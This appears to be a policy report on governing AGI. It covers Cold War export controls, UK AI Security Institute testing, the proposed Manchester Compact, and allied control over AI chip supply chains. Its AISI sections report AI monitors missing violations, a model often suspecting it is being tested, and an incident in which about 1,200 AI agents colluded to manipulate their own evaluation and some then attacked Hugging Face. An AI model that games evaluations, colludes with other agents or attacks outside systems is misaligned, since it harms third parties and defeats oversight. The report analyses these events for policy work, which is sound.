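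CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, attributes its early strength to American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. A 1951 American law threatened to cut off aid to any ally that broke the embargo, though Washington never carried out the threat. As aid shrank and trade grew, the allies pressed for looser rules. The embargo list fell from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958. Britain helped loosen the rules in 1957 by abandoning the extra restrictions on China that members had adopted during the Korean War.

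By the 1970s CoCom rejected few of its members' requests for exceptions. In 1977 it turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. American companies were also responsible for about two-fifths of that year's requests. Allied officials complained that American reviews took too long, and French officials suspected that members blocked sales to protect their own companies.

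Two companies in allied countries evaded shared export controls in the 1980s by giving their own governments false descriptions of what they were selling. In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links arranged to buy four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, through a small trading firm with an office in Moscow. The machines could shape propellers up to 30 feet across by moving along nine axes at once. CoCom, the group through which the US and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, prohibited sales of machines with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told the Japanese government that these had two, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and told its government that they were for simpler equipment. The Soviets installed the machines in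 a Leningrad shipyard and used them to make quieter submarine propellers. By one account, the deal came to light because an employee of the trading firm tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom.

The sale of the first four machines was worth about $17 million. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody really knew. The companies' punishments were modest by comparison. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A Norwegian inquiry found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. President Reagan blamed weak national control systems more than the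 individual companies (Reagan Library, 1987).

In the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), a panel of experts who had reviewed the intelligence judged that the Soviets were on average 5 to 10 years behind the West in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and weren't closing the gap. A later National Academies panel reached much the same conclusion in *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

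This lag is best treated as an upper limit on what CoCom achieved, because Soviet industry had other problems. The Soviet economy was bad at turning inventions into products, and the 1987 panel thought that copying Western equipment may have kept Soviet industry behind, because the copies were generally outdated. Spies also got round the controls. The Soviets reported meeting more than 3,500 of their requirements for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980, and said that about 70% of the items they obtained were under export control.

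Experts still disagree about whether the embargo was worth it. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023) argues that it was critical to the West's success. The 1987 study found that American controls hadn't significantly improved national security, and that the United States was losing 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year because of them (Los Angeles Times, *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*). These judgements are partly about different controls, so an embargo that all the allies applied to a short list could have been useful even if the extra American restrictions were a waste.

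CoCom is the closest precedent for today's controls on AI chips, but it would be a poor guide to controlling AI models. The 1987 panel noted that a few stolen semiconductors rarely helped the Soviets much, because making more of them took factories and skills that they lacked. Someone who steals a model's parameters can make perfect copies immediately, and needs only enough chips to run them. CoCom also never tried to slow down its own members, and even a perfect embargo on China would leave American companies free to build AGI.

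### When restraint spread

The four cases differ in how much countries had to give up, whether others could detect cheating, who could enforce the rules, and how many suppliers there were.

| Case | Value of what countries gave up | Could others catch cheating? | Main enforcer | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | High | Often, at sea | Royal Navy | Many traders, few large importing countries |
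| Biological weapons | Disputed, probably low for nuclear powers | Rarely | None | Any country with a good laboratory |
| Atomic bomb | Very high | Partly | None over the great powers | One country until 1949 |
| CoCom | Moderate, mostly lost sales | Sometimes, often years later | United States, through aid | Few at first, then many |
| AGI | Very high | Large data centres yes, their use no | None over both the US and China | Few developers at the frontier, more close behind |

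Restraint was easier to accept when a technology had little value, but low value was neither necessary nor sufficient. The slave trade was still profitable when it ended, and the Soviet Union built biological weapons that the United States had publicly dismissed. Restraint depends on how much the least willing country values the technology, and that country may judge its value quite differently from the others. A government that doubts AGI is possible might readily sign a ban, but one that thinks it is two years from building AGI will want much more in return.

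Detection worked best when inspectors could look for the equipment an activity required instead of having to catch someone doing it. British negotiators wanted the right to condemn a ship that was clearly equipped for slaving even if it had no slaves on board. Otherwise a captain could escape condemnation by putting the slaves ashore before the navy arrived. A limit on training runs would use the same approach, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can prove that a model is dangerous. The approach fails when the equipment has too many innocent uses, as with biological weapons.

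A dominant enforcer can change others' behaviour before it acts. Denmark banned its slave trade from 1803, four years before Britain abolished its own, partly because Danish officials expected Britain and France to end theirs and then pressure smaller countries. But the enforcer has to be willing to sustain the effort for a long time and strong enough to coerce those that refuse. The United States might be able to put this kind of pressure on its allies over AGI, and perhaps on companies that depend on its chips. It could not easily do the same to China, and it would first have to restrain its own developers.

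A technology with few suppliers is easier to control, but only until others learn to make it. CoCom lost much of its control over personal computers once Taiwan and South Korea could make them without controlled American parts, and its members stopped restricting most models in 1990. Frontier AI has few suppliers today, but open-weight models are only months behind, whereas Soviet industry was 5 to 10 years behind the West. An agreement that covered only the leading developers would need to include the next group almost immediately.

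## What can the UK change by testing, standards and diplomacy?

In late 2026 the British government was trying to influence AGI development by persuasion. Its testers examined new models for the companies that build them, and it was preparing technical standards to propose to other governments. In 2027 it will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Companies and other governments don't have to do what Britain asks in any of these roles, but some companies have changed their safeguards because of what British testers found.

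### How AISI tests a model

AISI, the government's testing body, grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". He announced the institute that November, and Narayan said it had over a hundred technical experts by October 2026.

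Developers decide whether AISI sees a model before release and what kind of access it gets. If a model with its safeguards on refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn how well the refusals work but not what the model could do for someone who got round them. To measure that, testers need a version without the safeguards, which ordinary customers can't buy.

OpenAI gave AISI this deeper access to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, so a model had to find and exploit a real weakness without help. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models succeeded. AISI ran the tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with either model.

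Findings from the AI Security Institute (AISI) don't bind anyone, and testers in other countries use different methods, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. A model that passes in London might therefore fail in Tokyo. AISI also keeps some of its methods secret, which makes its conclusions harder for outsiders to check. The secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a successful attack would help criminals. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that AISI took almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, then offered a date when the committee's members would be away.

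### What the tests have changed

The clearest evidence that testing changes companies' conduct comes from autumn 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI described how they had worked with AISI and its American counterpart to strengthen their safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes and better-trained filters. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way to bypass them.

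This was steering, because the companies changed their products. But neither company said it had delayed or cancelled a model as a result. Both also had their own reasons to fix the flaws, because they were embarrassing and fairly cheap to repair. A developer would find it much harder to accept advice to give up a model that its rivals were about to match.

Testing can also help people outside the labs. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected users because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Britain's was the only government outside the United States known to have tried a preview, according to the Financial Times' *UK in talks with Anthropic over Mythos access for banks*. AISI judged Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, and ministers cited this in an open letter urging business leaders to protect themselves (Wiggin's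 *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*). The finding also drew some attention abroad. Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, and promised to publish best practice on testing models that July (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

### When access stops

AISI's privileged position lasted about two months, until American export controls on Anthropic's models cut off its access in June 2026. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the administration used export law because an executive order signed earlier that month had given it no way to stop a model's release. The article quotes an objection that this denied the models to allied governments just when they needed them for cyber defence. AISI could evidently lose access to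 a model even if the developer was willing to share it.

Anthropic caused the next interruption by launching Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch. AISI couldn't sign up as a customer afterwards, because Anthropic offered the model only to approved partners.

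Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. British officials suspected that it was falling into line with the Trump administration, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. This could happen, but one withheld model is weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week or so earlier, as the Cabinet Office pointed out in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

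Voluntary access also gives AISI a reason to soften its criticism, because a developer it publicly embarrassed could exclude it from the next round of tests. AISI doesn't seem to have held back, since it was blunt about OpenAI's latest model in November. A legal right of access would still make it easier to criticise companies, at least those with staff or customers in Britain.

### The summits since Bletchley

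The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was Britain's first large diplomatic effort on AI safety. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed an international scientific report, which has appeared regularly since. Leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, but several had not given AISI early access six months later. By the end of 2024, AISI had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

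At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out what level of risk they considered intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below that level. At least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The industry's leaders therefore largely kept their promise to publish. But nobody outside a company can enforce its framework, and the company can rewrite the framework before releasing a model that would have broken it.

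Governments at Seoul also agreed to link their AI institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. Its joint tests help institutes find out why they get different results from the same model. Britain now chairs the network. China isn't a member, and the network has no authority over developers.

The summits then moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Later that week, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading the benefits of AI. After four summits,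 no government had accepted a binding limit on what its companies could build.

### The letter about AI that builds AI

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing use of AI to develop more AI. They warned that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain" (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government published the letter the next day.

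The worry is that more capable AI can do more research, which produces still more capable AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which this process needs no human intervention. It adds that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The companies haven't reached that point, but they are delegating much more of their research. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). At OpenAI, each researcher directs almost six working days of AI labour for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), a German summary of the letter. The summary also cites an estimate by METR,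 an AI evaluation group, that models are improving about twice as fast as a result. The companies measured their own work, and it isn't obvious what it means for an AI to "lead" research. Six days of AI labour may achieve less than six days of work by a good scientist. Still, both companies report a steep rise within a year.

Human checking hasn't kept up with the use of AI agents. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once on an internal platform. People read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records that an automated monitor had flagged. If 100 of the flagged records were serious and staff picked 50 at random, they would have a 5% chance of seeing any of the serious ones. Staff presumably start with the most alarming records, which should improve their chances, but they depend on the monitor to rank the records correctly.

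AI monitors make mistakes too. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the known violations when AISI had it review another model's behaviour. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, possibly because the reasoning made the violations look justified.

In 85% of AISI's runs, GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected that it was being tested. This could undermine AISI's whole approach, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Tests before release may also come too late, since by then a model may have spent months helping to build its successor. The letter therefore makes a strong case for inspecting how developers use AI inside their own labs, which today's voluntary tests mostly don't cover.

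### The Manchester Compact

Burnham responded by proposing an international agreement he calls the Manchester Compact. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November that he wanted G20 members to agree to it at their November 2027 summit. AISI, which had listed some areas for technical standards in October, was to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami on 14–15 December 2026. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries and created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

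The last Budget added £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Only part of this will pay for tests of frontier models. The cabinet committee could be just as useful, because a ministry that wants data centres and one that fears cyberattacks can each pursue its own AI policy until a prime minister decides between them.

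The compact's four guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the use of AI for good. As written, they are broad enough for almost any government to accept. The G20 could turn each one into either a statement with no practical effect or a rule that changes what developers do.

| Guardrail | A version that changes little | A version that would steer developers |
|---|---|---|
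| Human control | Leaders agree that people should stay in charge | Developers stop automated AI research whenever their monitoring fails an agreed test |
| Openness about risks | Companies publish a yearly safety report | Companies report serious incidents to governments within days, including those in internal use |
| Independent checks | Companies invite testers of their choice | An outside body can test a model before the company uses it for research |
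| AI for good | Leaders list beneficial uses | Companies keep agreed safeguards on any model that could help someone build a weapon |

An incident in July shows why the reporting rule would matter. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, worked together for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it, according to ai-monitor. A duty to report incidents would not have helped until OpenAI knew about the break-in, so developers would also need a duty to monitor their agents closely enough to detect incidents.

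### Agreement first or law first?

Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, and he gave no timetable for the law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is a retreat from Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the government should keep that promise because dangers that were hypothetical in 2024 are now real.

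Ministers have given different reasons for waiting. At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese said the copyright claim overstated the law. Developers who train on unlicensed material in Britain risk being sued by the copyright owners, but they can avoid that risk by buying licences or training abroad.

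The government's better argument is that no country can tackle AI's risks alone, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in September. An agreed standard would also spare developers from following different rules in each country, which would give them less reason to withhold models from Britain.

A British law would still be worth having, even though it wouldn't be enough. Britain would be asking other governments to make their developers report incidents and accept outside checks, neither of which it requires at home. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why China should impose duties on DeepSeek that Britain has not imposed on Google DeepMind. Several of the ten gaps a Commons committee found in November concern these duties.

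But the value of setting an example is easy to exaggerate. The EU has had a binding AI law since 2024, and the United States has not copied it. A short British law on access and incident reporting would be worth passing mainly for its direct effects. AISI would no longer depend on companies' goodwill for access to models they build or sell in Britain, and officials would learn which reporting rules work before proposing them to the rest of the G20.

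In September Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, went further than the compact by calling for a multinational treaty on the "regulated and safe development" of superintelligence, though not a ban. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a G20 statement but would take longer to negotiate, and its precise terms may deter governments that would sign a vague compact.

### What would count as success at the G20 in 2027?

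Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. But Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 is a sensible place to seek it, because both countries are members. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what its leaders agree, so either country could weaken the text or ignore it later.

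The compact would therefore be a success if the United States and China both accepted at least one duty from the right-hand column of the table, with a deadline and a way for others to check that developers were complying. Incident reporting is probably the easiest duty to start with, since it doesn't require anyone to stop building. The number of signatures would be a poor measure of success. If only middle powers signed, they might agree on better tests and share the results, but nearly all frontier development would take place outside the agreement.

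The timetable is a serious weakness. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months (Woollacott 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). If the doubling time stays at five months, AI will handle tasks more than four times as long by the November 2027 summit. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then.

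A crisis could speed up agreement on global rules. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. Britain's cyber agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, so a serious incident before the summit is quite possible. Governments would then want rules quickly, and they would be more likely to adopt AISI's standards if these were already detailed enough to use. The best evidence of success would be if, after the summit, an American or Chinese developer let outside testers examine a model it was still using only in its own labs.

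## How much control do allied democracies have over the chips that AGI needs?

A G20 agreement would work only if American and Chinese developers cooperated. But allied democracies, if they include the United States, have some power even over a developer that refuses. Nearly every frontier model depends on chips that companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea make together. Several stages are chokepoints, with so few suppliers that withholding their products would stop the rest. Britain supplies little of this, so it would have to act mainly through its allies.

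### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia, in California, designs the chips behind more than half of the world's AI compute. It is replaceable, since Google trains its models on chips it designs itself. Both companies use specialist software, most of it American, to lay out their chips' billions of transistors. Arm's instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, is a weaker chokepoint than its popularity suggests, because server makers could switch to the one Intel and AMD use or to RISC-V, which is free for anyone to use.

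A lithography machine prints the design onto a silicon wafer with light, one layer at a time. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus it. In 2025, a Chinese laboratory reportedly had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip with it.

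China has many of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, can print fairly fine features with them by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slow and expensive. China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so allied exports helped equip the industry that now makes Huawei's chips.

Between exposures, other machines coat the wafer with light-sensitive chemicals, deposit and etch material, and inspect it for defects. Most of the best of these machines come from Japan and the United States. The factory that uses all this equipment usually belongs to TSMC, in Taiwan. Its process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, twice as many as SMIC's best process in mass production, according to Epoch AI. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but a war over Taiwan would still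 cut off most of the supply. It would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of it. The last stage is packaging, in which TSMC or another company mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. China is closer to catching up in packaging, and Huawei hopes to achieve much of its improvement before 2028 by putting more silicon into each package.

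| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate share in 2025 | When China might have a full substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and Google (US) | Nvidia: more than half of AI compute | After 2030; Huawei trails by 3–4 years |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Three-quarters between them | Several years |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with Zeiss optics (Germany) | 100% | After 2030 |
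| Wafer coating and its chemicals | Tokyo Electron and others (Japan) | About 90% of the advanced market | Five years or more |
| Deposition, etching and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US) | KLA: more than half of inspection | Two years for simple machines, perhaps ten for the hardest |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced chips | After 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly 100% between them; SK Hynix about half | About 2030 or later |
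| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most packaging of leading AI chips | Two to four years |

The dates for chip design, lithography, fabrication and memory draw on Epoch AI's forecasts, and the others are rough guesses. The slowest substitute determines when China could make frontier chips in large numbers, because it would need all of them. A Chinese EUV machine, for example, would be of little use without the right chemicals and inspection tools.

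### Why Washington can stop a Dutch or Korean export

The United States dominates only some of these stages but claims authority over nearly all of them. Under its foreign direct product rule, a foreign company may need an American licence to sell something it made outside the United States using certain American technology or software, or equipment based on them. Every advanced chip factory has American machines. If TSMC uses American design software to make an advanced AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, it needs a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as Compute Law Blog explains.

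In 2020 the United States extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei within days, although Huawei was its second-largest customer. TSMC had little choice, because it needed American machines, spare parts and software to serve its other customers.

The Netherlands and Japan have their own export laws. The Dutch government has never let ASML send an EUV machine to China, and it held back a licence in 2019 after American lobbying. In 2023 both countries also restricted exports of some less advanced chipmaking equipment. When the United States extended its direct product rule to more of this equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan because both countries had similar controls. Washington could withdraw the exemption, which gives both governments a reason to keep their rules close to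 the American ones.

South Korea got no such exemption, and the same package of rules restricted sales of its HBM to China. Samsung and SK Hynix also have large factories in China that depend on American equipment. They now need annual American licences to ship chipmaking tools there, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. British companies face similar pressure. In 2022 Arm reportedly decided not to sell its most powerful data-centre designs to Alibaba because it expected the American and British governments to refuse licences.

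This gives the US far more freedom than it had in CoCom, the Cold War embargo group, where every member had a veto. But punishing its allies would also hurt the US. If it cut TSMC off from American machines, Nvidia would have no chips to sell. Allied governments also do much of the enforcement, since Dutch and Japanese officials decide on export licences for their own companies' machines. Gaps in the rules on servicing, for example, still let Chinese factories maintain equipment they can no longer buy.

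American policy is also unstable. For years BIS refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China by default. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 it began considering some sales case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one step above the H100. By November it was tightening the rules again. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the lack of a permanent legal framework among the weaknesses that help restricted chips reach China. An ally that gives up sales to China on Washington's advice can't be sure that Washington will stick to the policy.

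### How far behind is Huawei?

Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer, so its output is a reasonable test of whether the controls work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output will have the computing power of about 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, while Nvidia's will have that of 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Even the top of the estimate's range is only 6%. The gap may be wider in practice, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently.

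The controls aren't the only reason for this gap, since Nvidia was well ahead before they began. But Huawei's trouble getting memory is good evidence that the controls matter. Half of its 2026 chips will probably use a slower kind of memory that is easier to make in China. About a third will rely on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Chinese factories will make enough HBM for only 240,000 chips, or about 16% of the total.

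Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei got ten times as much usable HBM from smugglers in 2028 as from Chinese factories, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, separately reached a similar estimate. It assumes that Huawei will make more chips than Epoch AI expects, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, but still estimates their total computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's output doubles, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

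SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei. This is compatible with the low forecasts, because a processor without enough fast memory sits idle much of the time. It suggests that the controls on Korean memory limit Huawei more in the short term than the ban on EUV machines does. If the allies relaxed the memory controls, Huawei's output could rise quite quickly.

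Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein thought its share could fall to about 8%, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei can invest the money it earns from Nvidia's former customers. This drawback is real and will grow if Chinese factories master HBM and EUV in the 2030s. But China might well have protected Huawei anyway. The Chinese government restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, after the United States lifted its own restrictions on it.

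### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Chinese developers can also use smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and more than Britain could have had at the time. The true number could plausibly be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

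The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves little evidence. The researchers made one estimate from chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers and another from the number and size of dealers in China. The first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. For example, if investigators knew of 150,000 chips that reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. The estimate based on dealers was slightly higher, but the two overlapped considerably, which makes a very low total unlikely.

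Some of the alleged schemes were large. American prosecutors accused several people who worked for the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case proves that all the missing hardware reached China.

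Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

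A Chinese developer can install a smuggled Nvidia server in a data centre and start training. But a frontier model requires tens of thousands of such servers, plus spare parts and technical support, and an operation that large is harder to hide. Smuggling has probably helped several Chinese companies keep competing without giving any of them as many chips as OpenAI has.

### Renting chips abroad

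Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent access to restricted chips instead of smuggling them. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that were illegal to send to China and let a Chinese developer train a model on them. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed is also suspected of selling this kind of access.

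A new American rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies even if a foreign company has built the chips into its own product.

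BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A university department in Beijing could still rent a few dozen chips, but 760 are too few to train a frontier model.

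The rule adds up the chips in data centres that operate as one, so a cloud company can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across linked buildings. A developer might still rent 700 chips from each of 50 unconnected companies. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for serving customers or running many small experiments.

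BIS also required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it thought buyers there might divert them to China. American-owned companies in those countries are largely exempt. BIS is treating American ownership as a sign of trustworthiness, which may annoy governments that want local companies to build data centres.

The rule is weakest against data centres that already have their chips. Those that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A cloud company that wants Nvidia's next chips will probably comply, but one that plans to rent out its old chips for a few years and then close has less reason to. American officials can't simply enter a data centre in Johor and switch off the servers.

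Nvidia began pressing its customers before the rule came out. It reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). That would still let a large company earn nearly half its revenue from Chinese developers. Congress may go further. The House has passed a Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, and Nanos and colleagues list it among the legislation they expect to follow. A law would be harder for the next administration to reverse than a BIS rule.

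### Who can train, and for how long?

Controlling new chips can limit who trains models at the largest scale, and the effect grows quickly. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a country that buys no new chips will lose 62% of its share of the total in one year and 94% in three. The controls can work even if some chips get through, as long as that number stays small compared with the number the allies' own companies buy.

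But allied democracies can't recall chips they have already sold. In May 2026 BIS (2026) told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using restricted chips they already had. It could have ordered them to stop, but it would have needed other governments to enforce the order. Chips can run for many years with maintenance, so existing buyers could keep training models after a ban on new sales.

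Better methods also let a developer do more with the chips it has. Suppose that a developer has a fraction *r* of the chips it needs for a particular model today, and that methods improve by a factor *m* each year. It will be able to train that model after *t* years, where:

*t* = −ln(*r*) / ln(*m*)

If better methods triple what each chip can do every year, *t* is about 2.9 years for a developer with one twenty-fifth of the chips it needs, and 4.2 years for a developer with one hundredth. The developer's rivals would be much further ahead by then, so chip controls can preserve a lead for a long time. They are far less effective at keeping anyone from ever building AGI, because the compute needed to build it doesn't depend on how much rivals have.

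Chip controls also don't slow the alliance's own companies. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute raised their combined share by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The controls may speed up American developers, because a chip that Nvidia can't sell to a Chinese company will usually go to another buyer.

The allies could slow all AGI developers, American as well as Chinese, by rationing new EUV machines. Europe 2031 forecasts that about 700 of these machines will be in operation by 2031. Rationing would take years to have much effect, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they already have and would probably switch some of them from phone chips to AI chips. It would also raise the price of almost everything that contains an advanced chip.

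### Pax Silica

The United States is trying to organise its supply chain partners through a group called Pax Silica. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the group's first declaration in December 2025, according to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026). On 15 November 2026 the same seven countries signed a second, the San Francisco Declaration, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Neither Qatar nor the Emirates is a democracy, so the group isn't an alliance of democracies.

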